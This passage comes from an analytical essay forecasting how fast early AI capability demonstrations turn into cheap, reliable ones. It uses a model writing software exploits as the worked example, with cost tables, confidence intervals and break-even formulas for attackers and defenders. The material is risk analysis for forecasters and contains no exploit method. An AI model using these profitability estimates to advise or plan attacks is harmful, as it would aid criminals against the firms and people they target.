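The cases are weak evidence of how much delay such resistance causes. Nobody fought back against the puzzle solvers, and opponents were not the main reason self-driving took so long. Personal assistants face hostile web pages and emails, but they have other weaknesses too. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect today's AI abilities to become very cheap, except in adversarial situations, where both sides may need the newest models.

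### What nine cases can't settle

In the fast cases, results can be checked automatically, failures do little harm, and general AI progress helps. The slow cases lack at least one of these features. Nine cases are too few to weigh each feature separately. All the fast cases also date from 2022 or later, when companies were spending heavily on AI, so money may explain part of the speed that seems to come from automatic checks. The cases also started with different technology. The minivan's builders demonstrated it in 1995, long before the computers and sensors that a driverless service would use were available.

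The most reliable comparisons involve similar models or the same test. Software agents and personal assistants used similar models, which suggests that AI becomes dependable sooner at work that can be checked. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview attempted the same exploits, which shows that a success rate can rise from below 1% to a high level within months.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to treating early successes as steps on a continuous path to the goal. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes him on the mistake of counting any improvement in a program, "no matter how trivial", as progress towards AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to believing that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and argues that a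 serious problem may lie unnoticed between a limited success and the final goal.

The history of self-driving cars supports this. Mitchell recalls a 2016 forecast of ten million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. The situations the minivan could not handle required different abilities, as did the laboratory work that the virology test left out.

In the fast cases, people could measure progress, for example by counting how many drafts AlphaCode and its successor each needed to get the same result. Developers can also use a model's rare successes to train the next one, so an early demonstration can directly help build a more capable system.

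Dreyfus was criticising claims about progress towards general intelligence. These cases only partly answer him, because they support a much more modest forecast, that the same task will become cheaper. A first success doesn't guarantee the next one. Models that did well on ARC's grid puzzles, for example, scored below 1% on its first set of games. But this uncertainty doesn't show that general intelligence is out of reach, and Dreyfus went too far in the 1960s when he concluded that digital computers were near their limit.

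### Bounded and unbounded measures

Whether cheap models catch up with expensive ones depends on what we measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. Better hardware and algorithms help both, so their effective compute multiplies each year by b and a respectively, with b greater than a. If P(C) is performance with effective compute C, and both start from C₀, the smaller developer eventually catches up when

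P(bᵗ · C₀) − P(aᵗ · C₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows.

This always holds for a measure with a maximum, such as a success rate. It usually fails for a measure without one, because the measure would have to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Suppose the best models' time horizon doubles every four months and cheap models' every eight, with both starting at one hour. On Ord's simple model, after one year the best models succeed at a one-hour task 92% of the time and cheap models 78%. After four years, those rates are 99.98% and 98.9%, while the time horizons are 4,096 and 64 hours. Cheap models have almost caught up on success rate, which can't exceed 100%, but have fallen 64-fold behind on time horizon, which has no such limit. The same has happened in chess, where strong engines can still improve but one running on a cheap smartphone already beats the world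 champion.

The choice of measure can also make the same progress look slow or fast. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, success depended only weakly on task length, so the rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% was equivalent to staying at 60% on tasks about 40 times longer.

Self-driving was slow partly because reliability counted in nines has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a language model's error rate takes about 90 times more training compute. By the same formula, each additional nine, which is a tenfold cut in the error rate, would take about three million times more. No developer could add many nines through compute alone, so further gains in reliability have to come mostly from better methods and data.

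For many dangerous capabilities, the measure that matters first has an upper limit. A model may do most of its harm once it can reliably reproduce a software flaw or guide a beginner through the key steps of making a weapon. Cheap models should eventually reach that point too, although they can fall further behind expensive ones before they catch up.

The scale of an attack is unbounded. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures it by multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes. If AI doubles the number of attackers and each makes five times as many attempts, there are ten times as many attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that the number of attackers could rise soon, because unskilled people may already be able to exploit many unpatched systems. Speed and the ability to outwit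 defenders also have no obvious maximum, so the largest spenders may keep their lead in both. A crude demonstration usually tests whether a model can do the harmful task at all, which is a bounded question.

### Two successes in 200 attempts

Suppose a model completes a harmful task, such as writing an exploit for a certain program, in 2 of 200 attempts at $20 each. An automatic checker identifies the successes, and the testers have removed one of the program's protections. The attempts cost $4,000 in total, or $2,000 per success. With only two successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.12% to 3.6%, so the true cost per success could be from about $560 to $16,500.

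The table applies yearly falls of 5-fold and 10-fold to the cost per success, first as the testers measured it and then with two adjustments invented for illustration. Genewein and colleagues cite a study in which the price of reaching a fixed score fell 13-fold a year on average, so these rates are not extreme.

| Assumption | Yearly fall | Today | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
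| As tested | 5-fold | $2,000 | $400 | $80 | $16 |
| As tested | 10-fold | $2,000 | $200 | $20 | $2 |
| One success in ten also gets past the missing protection | 5-fold | $20,000 | $4,000 | $800 | $160 |
| One success in ten also gets past the missing protection | 10-fold | $20,000 | $2,000 | $200 | $20 |
| Defenders also stop half of those | 5-fold | $40,000 | $8,000 | $1,600 | $320 |
| Defenders also stop half of those | 10-fold | $40,000 | $4,000 | $400 | $40 |

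The $2,000 figure is already based on an automatic checker and harmless failures, so it needs no adjustment for either. If an expert had to inspect each attempt for $50 instead, each success would cost $5,000 even if tokens were free.

Next, the forecaster should ask how the successes were distributed across flaws. Suppose the testers made 20 attempts at each of ten flaws, and both successes came from the same flaw. Exploits for that flaw cost $200 each on average. For the other nine, no success in 180 attempts means the success rate is probably below 1.7%, so each exploit would probably cost at least about $1,200, if the model can produce one at all. The model may lack a skill those flaws require, and more attempts won't supply it.

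The rate to assume depends partly on how much a skill benefits from general progress. Tenfold a year is reasonable for a skill that improves along with commercial programming, while a specialised skill that no company is working on may not reach even fivefold. A new model can also exceed both rates, as when the cost of Firefox exploits fell an estimated 18-fold in two months.

The missing protection makes the largest difference in this example. Each obstacle that multiplies the price by ten adds one year to the forecast at the faster rate and 1.4 years at the slower one. If the model can't get past the protection at all, we can't project a price. The adjustment for resistance is the least certain, because defenders may fix the flaw next week or use the same model to find it before attackers do.

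### Why attackers can start sooner

Whether a 1% success rate is useful depends on what failures cost the person making the attempts. If a success is worth V, an attempt costs c and each failure does D of damage to that person, the average profit per attempt is

pV − c − (1 − p)D,

where p is the success rate. The attempts break even when

p = (c + D) / (V + D).

If a success is worth $5,000 and each attempt costs $20, an attacker who loses nothing more by failing breaks even at a success rate of 0.4%. The model's 1% is therefore already profitable if the missing protection doesn't matter. A company that has to pay $5,000 to repair each failure breaks even at 50.2%. Cheaper tokens would keep lowering the attacker's threshold, but even free attempts would leave the company's at 50%. With both adjustments from the table, the attack costs $40,000 per success and is unprofitable today. It would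 become profitable after about 11 months at the faster rate, or 15 at the slower one.

Researchers have made this argument about real attacks. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect AI agents to try thousands of targets and profit from a small share of them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, point out that if 10% of exploits fail because the model invented a flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. Defenders have less room for error because, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes, they have to keep their systems running, and a faulty security update can disrupt them.

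But failed attacks can hurt the attacker. In the example, an attacker with a 1% success rate loses money if each failure costs more than about $30, which can happen when defenders find and block the computers used in the attack. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* reports that failed intelligence operations often expose sources and methods that took effort to acquire. The Hacker News' *why ai does not need to be innovative* (2026) adds that ransomware gangs depend on victims believing that payment will restore their data. If faulty AI-written software destroys the data instead, other victims have less reason to pay.

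Different attackers would therefore wait for different improvements. An intelligence service could afford the $40,000 exploit today, but it might want a much higher success rate before risking exposure. A criminal group that attacks thousands of small firms could accept a very low success rate, but it would need the price to fall first.
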